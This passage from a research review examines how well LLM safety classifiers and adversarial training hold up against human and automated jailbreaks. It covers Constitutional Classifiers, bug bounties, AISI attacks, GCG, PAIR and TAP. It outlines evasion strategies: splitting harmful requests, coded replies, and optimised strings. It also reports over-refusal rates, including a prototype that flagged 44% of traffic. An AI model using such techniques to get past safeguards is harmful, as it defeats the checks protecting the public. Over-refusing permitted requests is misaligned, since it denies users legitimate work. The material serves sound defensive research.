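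Anthropic tested the classifiers on machine-generated attacks, with no people involved. Without classifiers, Claude blocked 14% of the attempts, and with them it blocked more than 95%. The attempts included 5,681 held-out ones that used techniques absent from the training data. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's public account of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the rise in refusals wasn't statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

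Chemists would have noticed the classifiers more than most users. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of users' chemistry-related queries, on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused, and wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a set of very hard but harmless chemistry problems.

The 95% score doesn't show that the lower-compute version was as robust as the prototype, because the bounty participants never attacked the lower-compute version. The held-out attacks were new to the classifiers but mostly familiar to the developer, since Sharma and colleagues had assembled them from published techniques, text transformations and tricks that their own red-teamers had found. They also chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their dataset, within limits on over-refusal, which may have inflated the score a little. The test was also static, so the attacks couldn't adapt to the classifiers'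 responses.

In a second comparison, Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the constitution from the bounty and replayed the sample of human participants' prompts. Fewer prompts succeeded against the new classifiers than against the prototype, and the new classifiers refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Most of the prototype's refusals therefore seem to have been unnecessary for stopping those particular prompts, though this test was also static.

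### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with one question. Anthropic counts 339 participants, which matches the number who passed the first question, so the figure may leave out people who passed none. Participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours.

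Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another entrant's jailbreak borderline universal, because the attacker had to feed in parts of one answer and change the prompt substantially for some other questions. The other two entrants got answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

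Participants in the demonstration found a universal jailbreak within a week, although the automated test had seemed to suggest that the classifiers would stop such attacks. In that test, which used the classifiers that needed less compute, no single attack technique had produced answers to all ten questions. The demonstration may not have used exactly the same classifiers, but it covered the same subject with the same method. A person can keep revising an attack until one version works, and then reuse it.

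The demonstration's classifiers were broken after fewer hours than the prototype, but that alone doesn't show they were weaker, because attackers had an easier task. They had to answer eight questions, all in one area, instead of ten. The contest was also open to people whom the first bounty's selection might have missed. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while those in the first bounty usually got such feedback only once. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to test an answer by trying to follow it, which is much slower.

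The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Most people had resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the two participants who had stopped one level short, so the errors probably didn't change the number of winners.

### What people found that training had missed

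*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of weakness that further testing uncovered in this design. An attacker can spread a harmful request over several pieces of text that each look harmless, so the input classifier fails to recognise it. An attacker can also get the model to reply in disguised language that looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request.

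Sharma and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem and trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code, because the output classifier wouldn't be able to interpret a coded answer. The system therefore relied on the input classifier to recognise every such request. Attackers could hide both the request from the input classifier and the meaning of the answer from the output classifier.

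No amount of synthetic data could have fully fixed the output classifier, because it receives only the reply and not the request. If the same innocent-looking reply appears in two conversations and the request makes it dangerous in only one, the classifier must block both or allow both, so it gets one wrong. In the distribution-shift inequality, this error is part of *β*, the lowest combined error that any single model could reach. To lower *β*, the developer has to give the classifier more context, such as the request.

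Cunningham and colleagues did this by replacing the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It was the earlier type of input classifier, trained on synthetic data in the usual way, but it kept reading as the reply was generated. The first repair therefore changed the classifier's input but not the kind of data it was trained on.

The attacks also made the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues wrapped the questions in each of two attacks of this sort, it scored 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Someone who got past the classifiers this way would often have received wrong answers. However, the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other versions that reduce accuracy less.

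### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues tested the old design and three successors in paid human red-teaming. In each test, participants tried to get answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
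|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the old design were universal at half detail, and the attackers reported that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. One universal attack succeeded against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

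Seeing the whole exchange plausibly made the difference, but the classifier that now checked replies was also larger than the old output classifier. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model mattered much. Chance could also explain a good part of the gap, since the second row has only two vulnerabilities.

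The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so the next system worked in two stages. A small classifier screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a stronger classifier for the final decision. The two-stage system used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute and had almost the same rate of vulnerabilities. No attack from the bounty got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

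According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty offered up to $35,000, and its participants made more than half a million queries. A large, well-paid bounty can therefore miss attacks that specialists with better tools can find.

The final system replaced the small first classifier with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's own internal activity. It calculates a weighted sum of those signals as the model works through the conversation. If the result looks suspicious, a second classifier reads the exchange and the system combines both scores:

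final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The repair had again changed what information the system could use. The probe and the external classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught attacks that one alone would have missed. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final reply.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got it to answer all eight questions, even at half detail. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the prototype's 44%. Even if the final system were no more robust than the prototype, it would show that a classifier can resist human attackers for a long time without refusing a large share of ordinary requests.

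The rates in the table are less comparable than they look, because they count vulnerabilities per query and the number of queries depends on how people work. In the last test, participants made an attempt about every 30 seconds, so some were probably using scripts. Someone who finds a weakness by sending 10,000 slight variations of one idea makes the system look more robust than someone who finds the same weakness with 100 careful prompts. The bounty's rules also changed from the two-stage system onwards. Participants received sample questions with grading criteria, half of the questions were new, and the rewards favoured universal attacks more strongly. These changes probably helped the attackers, which makes the low rates for the last two systems somewhat more impressive.

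### Stored attacks and live results

Cunningham and colleagues made many of their design choices before people attacked the finished system, using a static test of about 7,000 stored exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get information about weapons. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used to train classifiers, which implies that other red-teamers' exchanges had. The later classifiers may therefore have learned from some human attacks as well as synthetic ones, so we can't tell from their results what synthetic data would achieve alone.

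In this test, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier that uses much more compute. Combining the two did better than either alone. When people later attacked the system built on that combination, they found vulnerabilities at the lowest rate of the four systems. The static and human results therefore agreed in direction, at least for this choice.

That is modest evidence that stored human attacks can predict live results. The final system's rate depends on a single vulnerability, and there are no static scores for all four systems to compare with the live ones. Cunningham and colleagues also chose each combination's weights using the same attacks they then tested it on. They caution against relying only on synthetic benchmarks, because developers can overfit their system to a limited set of test cases. They recommend regular human red-teaming as well.

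As with the 128 leaked tokens, ordinary software bugs kept creating ways around the classifiers during development. No static score for a classifier would reveal a mistake in the code that connects it to the model.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, has attacked safeguards from several companies. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of its red-teaming work says his team found several attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix the vulnerabilities. The team did the same with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. These testers had time, experience and direct contact with the developers, so their attacks are a harder test than those of most bounty participants.

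In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. For some kinds of malicious request, however, jailbreaking one model took experts 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. The protection varied a lot between models and covered only particular kinds of request. Anthropic's classifiers have the same limit by design, since one trained on rules about chemical weapons isn't meant to detect requests for help with a bank robbery.

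In a more recent case, AISI needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the technology news site The Decoder reported in 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks where the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The result is weak evidence about synthetic training in particular, because it doesn't show how OpenAI had trained those safeguards. Still, it makes assuming that Anthropic's results with weapons questions carry over to other companies or other kinds of misuse risky.

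In February 2026, AISI described what its researchers believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers, although developing it triggered many flags. Anthropic points out that outside a contest it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness. It left them unchanged during the February 2025 demonstration so that people could study a fixed target. An attacker whose method takes thousands of blocked attempts to develop would have a harder time against a company that monitored flags, unless they could spread the attempts over many accounts.

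## Does training on human attacks protect against automated ones?

Training on human-written attacks seems to give some protection against automated ones. Llama 2, a chatbot that Meta trained on attacks from people, resisted about nine in ten attacks written by prompted models but only two-thirds of the strings that GCG found. A small classifier trained on two rounds of human attacks gained almost no robustness to word swaps. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on whether training on automated attacks protects against human ones, because most of the researchers were studying other questions and their models differ in many ways besides the source of their training attacks.

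### How human attacks became training data

In an early example, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan and colleagues had people write messages to get past a classifier of offensive speech, then trained the classifier on those messages. In 2021, Xu and colleagues extended the idea to whole conversations with Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset in which people tried to draw unsafe replies from chatbots.

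Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic followed in 2022 with 38,961 human attacks. According to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), a safety dataset that reviews this work, they found that models trained with human feedback became harder for people to break as they got larger, whereas plain language models did not.

### A classifier that took people twice as long to beat

Also in 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much adversarial training slowed attackers down. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a language model continued short excerpts from fan fiction, and a classifier had to block any continuation that injured a character. An attack succeeded if it contained an injury that the classifier missed. The researchers collected training examples in three rounds:

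1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand and could see the classifier's score as they worked.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the hand-written attacks. The researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases, all of which the classifier had accepted as harmless.
3. Contractors produced another 4,904 examples with the help of software. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it.

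People labelled every example, because many turned out to contain no injury. To keep the training set the same size, the researchers removed one ordinary example for each new one. Contractors then attacked the original and final classifiers. The table gives the average time they needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
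| Without software | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With software | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to beat the classifier, both with and without software, and the classifier did no worse on ordinary story continuations. However, software helped attackers at least as much after training as before, cutting their time by 35% against the original classifier and by 41% against the final one.

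Training on unaided human attacks gave the classifier some resistance to partly automated ones, in which a program proposes changes and a person chooses among them. Attackers with this software needed longer to beat the classifier trained only on hand-written examples than to beat the original, and longer again after each later round. The final classifier had trained on software-assisted attacks, so the increase from 13 to 26 minutes isn't a test of transfer.

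Ziegler and colleagues had no fully automated attacker to test. They tried to train one by rewarding a language model for passages on which two classifiers disagreed, but its output was repetitive and often consisted of harmless passages that one classifier had wrongly blocked. Two-thirds of the added training examples were GPT-3 paraphrases of human ideas, so the experiment did not test training on human-written attacks alone.

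### Word swaps against a classifier trained on human attacks

Sinha and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring how often human and machine attacks succeeded against BERT-Large as they trained it on more human attacks. The table gives the success rate per attack.

| Attacks | No human attacks in training | Round 1 added | Rounds 1 and 2 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, round 1 | 78% | 56% | 47% |
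| Human, round 2 | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| Human, round 3 | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| TextFooler | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| DI | 76% | 87% | 79% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Training on two rounds of human attacks helped the classifier resist human attackers, including in round 3, which it had never trained on. It barely helped against TextFooler, even though TextFooler changed only a few words in the round 1 attacks. By the end of training, the human attacks in the round 1 test set fooled the classifier less than half the time, while similar statements with a few words swapped almost always fooled it.

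DI and ICE, the generators that imitate human attackers, had also learned from the human attacks in round 1. Even so, ICE's attacks succeeded more often after the target model was trained on those human attacks than before.

The figures for machine attacks probably come from very few attacks, because Sinha and colleagues counted only those whose labels they had confirmed by hand. If these were among the 100 examples they checked per generator, TextFooler's fall from 96% to 94% amounts to one attack and ICE's rise to eight. The figures are still good evidence that training on human attacks gave no large protection against these machine attacks, but only weak evidence that it made the classifier more vulnerable to them.

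### Llama 2 under automated attack

For chatbots, Llama 2 is a useful case because people wrote nearly all the attacks in its safety training. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report, annotators received a list of risky topics and attack styles, then wrote prompts they expected to draw unsafe replies. At first they also wrote a safe answer to each prompt. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to reinforcement learning. Annotators wrote further attacks and picked the safest of several replies, and Meta used their choices to train a second model to score replies for safety.

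In one experiment on the mix of training data for Llama 2, Meta's full set had about 100,000 safety samples and 900,000 helpfulness samples. More than 350 people also red-teamed the models, and Meta trained on data from those exercises. The attacks came from people, although Llama 2 generated some of the safe answers. Meta had it answer attacks with an extra instruction to be safe, then trained it on the better answers.

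The process made the model harder for people to beat. Over several rounds, the rate at which red-teamers broke the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour to 0.45.

Mazeika and colleagues later ran automated attacks against a model of the same size. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the month GCG's inventors published it, so Llama 2's training almost certainly contained no GCG strings. R2D2 was trained on GCG strings but no human attacks. The table gives the share of test cases on which each attack succeeded.

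| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forbidden request | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Stored human jailbreaks | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 9.3% | 48.0% |
| TAP, which explores several revisions at once | 9.3% | 60.8% |
| AutoPrompt, an older string search | 15.3% | 5.5% |
| GCG | 32.5% | 5.5% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different GCG figures, 31.8% for Llama 2 and 5.9% for R2D2. With either set of figures, Llama 2 did much better than R2D2 against attacks written in readable prose, including machine-written ones, and R2D2 did much better against optimised strings. Although a program had reworked AutoDAN's prompts, they did no better against Llama 2 than a plain request, perhaps because AutoDAN starts from the sort of text that Meta's annotators wrote. GCG's strings, which look nothing like what an annotator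 would write, raised the success rate from 0.8% to 32.5%.

GCG takes about 20 minutes per attack and a third of its attacks work, so it would get roughly one success an hour, compared with about one every two hours for Meta's red-teamers. The comparison is rough, because the red-teamers could count any unsafe reply as a success, while GCG had to produce particular replies. GCG also needs the model's parameters, which Meta had made public. Still, the resistance built through hundreds of people's work didn't stop a program from beating the model quickly.

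Greater size didn't protect models from automated attacks either. GCG succeeded on 30.0% of test cases against the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 37.5% against the 70-billion-parameter version, and Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within any model family. Ganguli and colleagues had found that larger models were harder for people to break. The two studies tested different models, so their results don't conflict, but a trend measured with human attackers needn't hold for automated ones.

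It is harder to say how much of Llama 2's resistance came from training on human attacks. R2D2 and Llama 2 have different base models, and Llama 2 had far more safety training of every kind. It may have withstood PAIR and TAP partly because it tended to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. According to *Llama 2*, the model sometimes had trouble telling whether a prompt was safe if it contained a word like "bomb", although it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

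Meta built the models needed to separate these causes. The six versions were trained on the same amount of helpfulness data and between 0% and 100% of the safety data. Safety scores improved as the share of safety data rose, but Meta tested the versions only on its own prompts, using its own scoring models. Running GCG and PAIR against all six would have shown how much protection each additional batch of human attacks gave.

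### When only the known jailbreaks stop working

HarmBench also includes results for the June and November 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. These results suggest what can happen when a developer fixes jailbreaks that people have already found.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November | GPT-4, June | GPT-4 Turbo, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored human jailbreaks | 24.5% | 2.8% | 11.3% | 2.6% |
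| PAIR | 46.8% | 35.0% | 39.3% | 33.0% |
| TAP | 47.7% | 39.2% | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| GCG strings made on other models | 38.9% | 42.5% | 22.0% | 22.3% |

Between the two dates, the success rate of stored human jailbreaks fell by 89% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 77% on GPT-4. The success rates of PAIR and TAP fell by 15% to 25%, and GCG's did not fall.

The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have learned to recognise the jailbreaks themselves. Plain forbidden requests worked on it 33% of the time, but requests inside a well-known, human-written jailbreak worked only 2.8% of the time. If the model had learned which requests to refuse, it should have refused the plain ones too.

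This explanation is a guess, because HarmBench doesn't report what OpenAI trained these models on, and GPT-4 Turbo may differ from GPT-4 in many other ways. But we would expect this pattern from a model trained on a public list of human jailbreaks. Anyone testing such a model with that list would greatly overestimate its resistance to a program that writes new jailbreaks.

### GPT-5.1 against a stronger attacker

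Llama 2 may also have done well against PAIR and TAP because those attackers were weak. Both used prompted models from 2024 or earlier, which had not been trained to attack.

Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as having had substantial robustness training, including training to follow the instruction hierarchy, but none against a strong automated red-teamer such as GPT-Red. It resisted only 5.2% of the machine-written attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These attacks are mostly readable text, so machine attacks can evidently be hard to resist even when they resemble human writing.

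This is only suggestive evidence that human attacks prepare models poorly for strong machine attacks. The two models differ in much besides their adversarial training, and GPT-5.1's training attacks probably came from the usual mixture of human and machine sources. Its failure is therefore evidence against ordinary robustness training in general, of which human attacks are one part.

The choice of attacks also exaggerates the gap. Almost any model would do badly on attacks selected for beating closely related models, as GPT-Red's were. Almost any model would also do well on attacks from a source it had trained against, and GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red. A fairer test would use an attacker that neither model's developer had used in training.

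### What each source of attacks leaves out

The small number of human attacks is a weaker argument against relying on them than it seems. Even 100,000 human prompts are a negligible sample of the roughly 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, any of which an automated search could try. But a model that learns the underlying rule doesn't need to have seen each string. GCG's strings are equally few compared with all possible prose, so the same argument would count against training on them.

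More seriously, human attackers repeatedly miss the same kinds of failure. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their contractors tended to write borderline or ambiguous injuries, especially against the more robust classifiers. When the researchers used the same software, they found more blatant failures, partly because they searched differently. Attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on its predecessors. Most of the remaining weaknesses had therefore been there from the start, and adding almost 19,000 examples had not removed them.

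Human attacks can also include the right technique in too weak a form. People in the Gray Swan contest imitated models' private reasoning, as GPT-Red did, but far less successfully. A developer who trained on those attempts might still have been unprepared for GPT-Red's version, even though the training data included the same type of attack.

Defenders of human red-teaming can reply that people choose starting points for attacks that a program wouldn't. GCG keeps the forbidden request fixed and changes only the string that accompanies it, so however long it runs, it won't split the request across a conversation or present it as part of a different task. Meta's red-teamers, who included specialists in law, election fraud and cybersecurity, tried such approaches and reported that early versions of Llama 2 often refused a direct request but complied when it was part of another kind of task.

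R2D2's results support this reply. It was trained against a thorough search for one kind of string, yet TAP still succeeded on 60.8% of test cases by rewriting the request in prose. A trained attacker such as GPT-Red starts from a wider range of ideas than GCG, which weakens the reply somewhat. But GPT-Red works only within the tasks and insertion points that its developers chose, so it can't produce attacks like the one CAISI's experts found.

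Both sides of this dispute assume that a model mainly resists attacks similar to those it was trained on. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo fits that assumption well. If a model instead learned the rule behind the attacks, as GPT-5-Mini seems to have done in part, it would matter less whether its training attacks came from humans or machines.

### An experiment that varies only the source

None of these comparisons changes only who wrote the training attacks while keeping their number the same. An experiment that did so could go like this:

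1. Have people and an attacker model attack the same chatbot on the same tasks. Let both see its replies and revise, and keep 10,000 successful attacks from each.
2. Make four copies of the chatbot. Train one on harmless requests only. Train the others on those requests plus 10,000 attacks, which come from people for the second copy, from the attacker model for the third, and half from each for the fourth.
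3. Produce the correct responses in the same way for every copy, and use the same amount of compute.
4. Attack all four copies with several automated methods that played no part in the training, such as GCG and a separately trained attacker. Give each method the same number of attempts on every copy, and let it adapt.
5. Check how often each copy refuses harmless requests.

If the second copy resisted the new attacks better than the first, training on human attacks would have given some protection against automated ones. Comparing the second and third copies would show whether training on machine-written attacks gave more. Using several test methods is important because a single one might resemble the attacker model from step 1, which would favour the third copy.

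Researchers could run a cheaper version with existing collections, such as the attacks from Tensor Trust or HackAPrompt, a public prompt-hacking competition. But people wrote those attacks against older models, so many might no longer work, which would make the human set weaker for a reason unrelated to who wrote it.

Comparing equal numbers of human and machine attacks would also hide the main practical advantage of machines, which is that they can produce more attacks for the same money. At the Gray Swan contest's rate, 10,000 successful human attacks would cost about $46,000 in prizes, plus the cost of running the contest. A developer choosing how to spend that money would want a second comparison that gives each source the same budget and lets the attacker model write as many attacks as its budget allows.

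## Which training choices help robustness carry over?

A developer who trains a model against machine-generated attacks has to decide how the attacker works, how varied its attacks are, which harmless requests to mix in, how much data to use, and whether to start from attacks that people wrote. These choices all seem to affect how well a model resists attacks it hasn't trained on. But researchers have nearly always compared the options using machine attacks or stored human ones, so we know more about which choices help in general than about which help against people who can revise their attacks.

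### An attacker that learns

Wallace and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker by training a smaller GPT-5-series model against each. The tasks came from IH-Challenge, the set of exercises OpenAI used to train GPT-5-Mini.

- The first attacker was frozen, meaning that its parameters never changed, and it couldn't query the defender.
- The second was also frozen, but it could try its attacks on the defender and revise them.
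- The third learned by self-play, so reinforcement learning improved it as the defender improved.

The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and was the most robust to held-out attacks. This makes sense because an attacker that learns should find harder attacks for the defender to train on.

Two further experiments compared different kinds of attacker. In the first, an attacker that made its queries in sequence and could learn from each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, especially when both had many queries. In the second, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender. It became good at beating that defender, but it did worse against others than an attacker trained by self-play and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. Self-play attacks therefore seem to be useful partly because the defender also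 improves.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar advantage for self-play in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They had a single model play attacker and defender in turn. Its attacks were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, based on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. As a defender, it was more robust on safety benchmarks than one trained against a fixed attacker. Wallace and colleagues present their work as a much larger version of this approach, with more varied tasks and goals.

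Liu and colleagues also argue theoretically that self-play could produce robustness to human attackers. In self-play, one side's gain is the other's loss, and at equilibrium neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. If some input still beat the defender, the attacker could gain by switching to it. A defender at equilibrium would therefore resist every input that the attacker could have written, including anything a person might type. In practice, training stops long before anyone could show that it has reached an equilibrium, and the attacker switches only to weaknesses that it can find. The argument is a good reason to try self-play, but it doesn't guarantee that any actual model will be robust.

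The experimental evidence comes almost entirely from machine attacks. Wallace and colleagues compared the three defenders by averaging their results on OpenAI's six sets of direct prompt injections. Five sets are machine attacks, and one contains human attacks from the game Tensor Trust. Four of the machine sets contain only attacks from trained attackers, and the fifth contains some. This probably favours the defender that had trained against a trained attacker, so its advantage could be smaller against human attackers.

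The live human test of GPT-5-Mini covers only the second method, because the model was trained against a frozen attacker that could query the defender. Nobody has published the same test on otherwise identical models trained by the other two methods. That comparison would show whether self-play is also the best preparation for human attackers.

### More than one kind of attack

In Wallace and colleagues' early runs, attackers that faced a single defender often became less varied, which their reward encouraged. Suppose tactic A works 90% of the time on one defender and 10% on another, while tactic B does the reverse. An attacker that only meets the first defender should always use A. An attacker that meets each defender half the time would succeed 50% of the time by always using A, but 90% of the time by finding out which defender it faces and choosing the better tactic.

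Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders to see whether it would learn to tailor its attacks. The failed transfers between those models suggest that it did. But the experiment measured how varied the attacks were, not how robust a model trained on them would be. A direct test would train one defender on attacks developed against a single model and another on attacks developed against nine, then test both on new attacks. The closest experiment is the one on images by Tramèr and colleagues, in which adding attacks made on other networks to the training data reduced errors on held-out attacks.

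Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 on strings from only one attack method, GCG. The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B on other attack methods.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA, another string search | 62.8% | 0.2% |
| UAT, an older string search | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| Zero-shot, written by a model without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| PAP, which rewrites a request persuasively | 32.9% | 24.3% |
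| Stochastic few-shot, which builds on earlier attempts | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| TAP, which explores several revisions at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The baseline for these success rates is a plain forbidden request, which worked about 65% of the time on Zephyr and 14.2% on R2D2. GBDA, UAT and zero-shot attacks did no better than a plain request on either model, so their failure against R2D2 is weak evidence that it resists clever attacks. The other three attacks all beat a plain request on R2D2, and the two that build on earlier attempts did so by about 29 and 47 percentage points.

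Mazeika and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may need several diverse attacks to produce robustness that generalises. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not train a second version on a mixture of attacks, such as GCG and TAP. They also did not use live human attackers.

Mazeika and colleagues mention that Jain and colleagues got negative results in 2023 from training on a fixed set of harmful prompts. R2D2's training kept updating its attacks and produced some broad gains. This fits the argument for an adaptive attacker, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Adaptation and variety are also separate choices, since R2D2's attacker adapted throughout training but used only one method.

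### Harmless requests in the training mix

Guo and colleagues tested how the task mix affects results by leaving out some of IH-Challenge's four parts: single-rule tasks, multi-rule tasks, strict-format tasks and harmless requests that look forbidden. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, including for over-refusal.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal score | Safety | Helpfulness |
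|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without harmless requests | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Without harmless requests or single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Leaving out the harmless requests made the model slightly more robust, reducing its failures under attack from 5.9% to 4.3%. But its failures on harmless requests rose from 5.0% to 16.9%, and its helpfulness on difficult safety-related conversations fell by 16 percentage points. A developer who looked only at robustness and safety would choose this version, even though it is probably the worst product of the three.

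More surprisingly, the third version, which also removed the single-rule tasks, regained most of the lost helpfulness and more than half of the lost over-refusal score. Many of these tasks involve a password, a PIN or a banned word, so a model can do well on them by refusing whenever one comes up. Guo and colleagues had worried about this shortcut. The harder tasks may leave less room for it, though the comparison can't show how the model solved either kind.

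The robustness averages include some stored human attacks, such as those from Tensor Trust, but live human attackers faced only the version trained on all four parts. A live test might have made the second version look better, because a model that refuses to discuss PINs at all won't reveal one to a human attacker. Resistance based on over-refusal can therefore transfer to human attackers. Training on harmless requests matters because it teaches the model to distinguish an attack from an ordinary question, which is the kind of robustness a developer wants to transfer.

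Training safeguard classifiers on harmless examples increased their measured robustness. Sharma and colleagues trained versions of their chemical-weapons classifiers with and without synthetic data generated from the rules about permitted content. Both versions also trained on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Adding the synthetic data improved robustness by more than 40%.

Guo and colleagues measured robustness differently, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. Sharma and colleagues set each classifier's blocking threshold to keep mistaken refusals within a limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons production needs a more lenient threshold to meet that limit, so it misses more attacks. Guo and colleagues didn't hold refusals constant, so their model could gain robustness by refusing more. If they had compared the versions at equal rates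 of mistaken refusal, the harmless requests might have helped their model too.

Sharma and colleagues also removed one kind of permitted content at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as computer hacking. The last kind counts as permitted because these classifiers should detect only chemical weapons. Removing any of the three worsened performance, especially for the output classifier. All of this evidence comes from automated tests, and no human attackers tried the different versions.

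Classifiers built on a language model without safety training also did better than those built on the safety-trained version. Sharma and colleagues think that safety training had already given the model a broader idea of harm (for example, that all discussion of explosives is dangerous), which made the narrower rule harder to learn. Training the safety-trained model further to be helpful regardless of harm didn't fix the problem.

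### More data and larger classifiers

Sharma and colleagues varied three aspects of scale separately. They trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, trained classifiers of one size on different amounts, and changed how many kinds of transformation, such as translation or paraphrasing, they used to create more training examples. They then measured how many attacks each classifier caught at a fixed false positive rate.

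Larger classifiers and those trained on more data caught more attacks. Training on more kinds of transformation generally helped too. The transformation experiment used only a quarter of the usual training data, so the benefit wasn't simply a result of a very large dataset.

The result most relevant to transfer is that larger input classifiers, which read the user's input, had a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Increasing their size therefore improved more than their ability to recognise the kinds of attacks they had trained on, which fits what Howe and colleagues found for larger models.

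Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones, probably for reasons other than excellent generalisation. The attacks used transformations that were new to the input classifier, but the output classifier saw only the model's replies, which weren't necessarily unusual. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that these attacks more often damaged the quality of the replies, which may have made the replies look suspicious. A skilled person would try to find an attack that leaves the reply intact, so this result is a poor guide to human attackers.

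Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on harmless chemistry questions than equally robust smaller ones. The smaller, practical classifiers probably blocked so many hard chemistry problems partly because they lacked the chemistry knowledge to identify harmless questions.

Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within model families, but they compared finished chatbots that developers had trained in different ways. Sharma and colleagues gave classifiers of every size the same data and training settings. The two results are compatible if size helps a model learn more from good adversarial training but gives it little protection without such training.

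None of the scaling experiments used live human attackers. Anthropic's bounties tested classifiers of different sizes, but those systems also differed in other ways. The closest human evidence comes from Bartolo and colleagues, who found that training on another 1.5 million synthetic questions did not make their question-answering model more resistant to human attackers. Developers may do better to spend money on new kinds of transformation than on millions more examples from one generator.

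### Multiplying what people find

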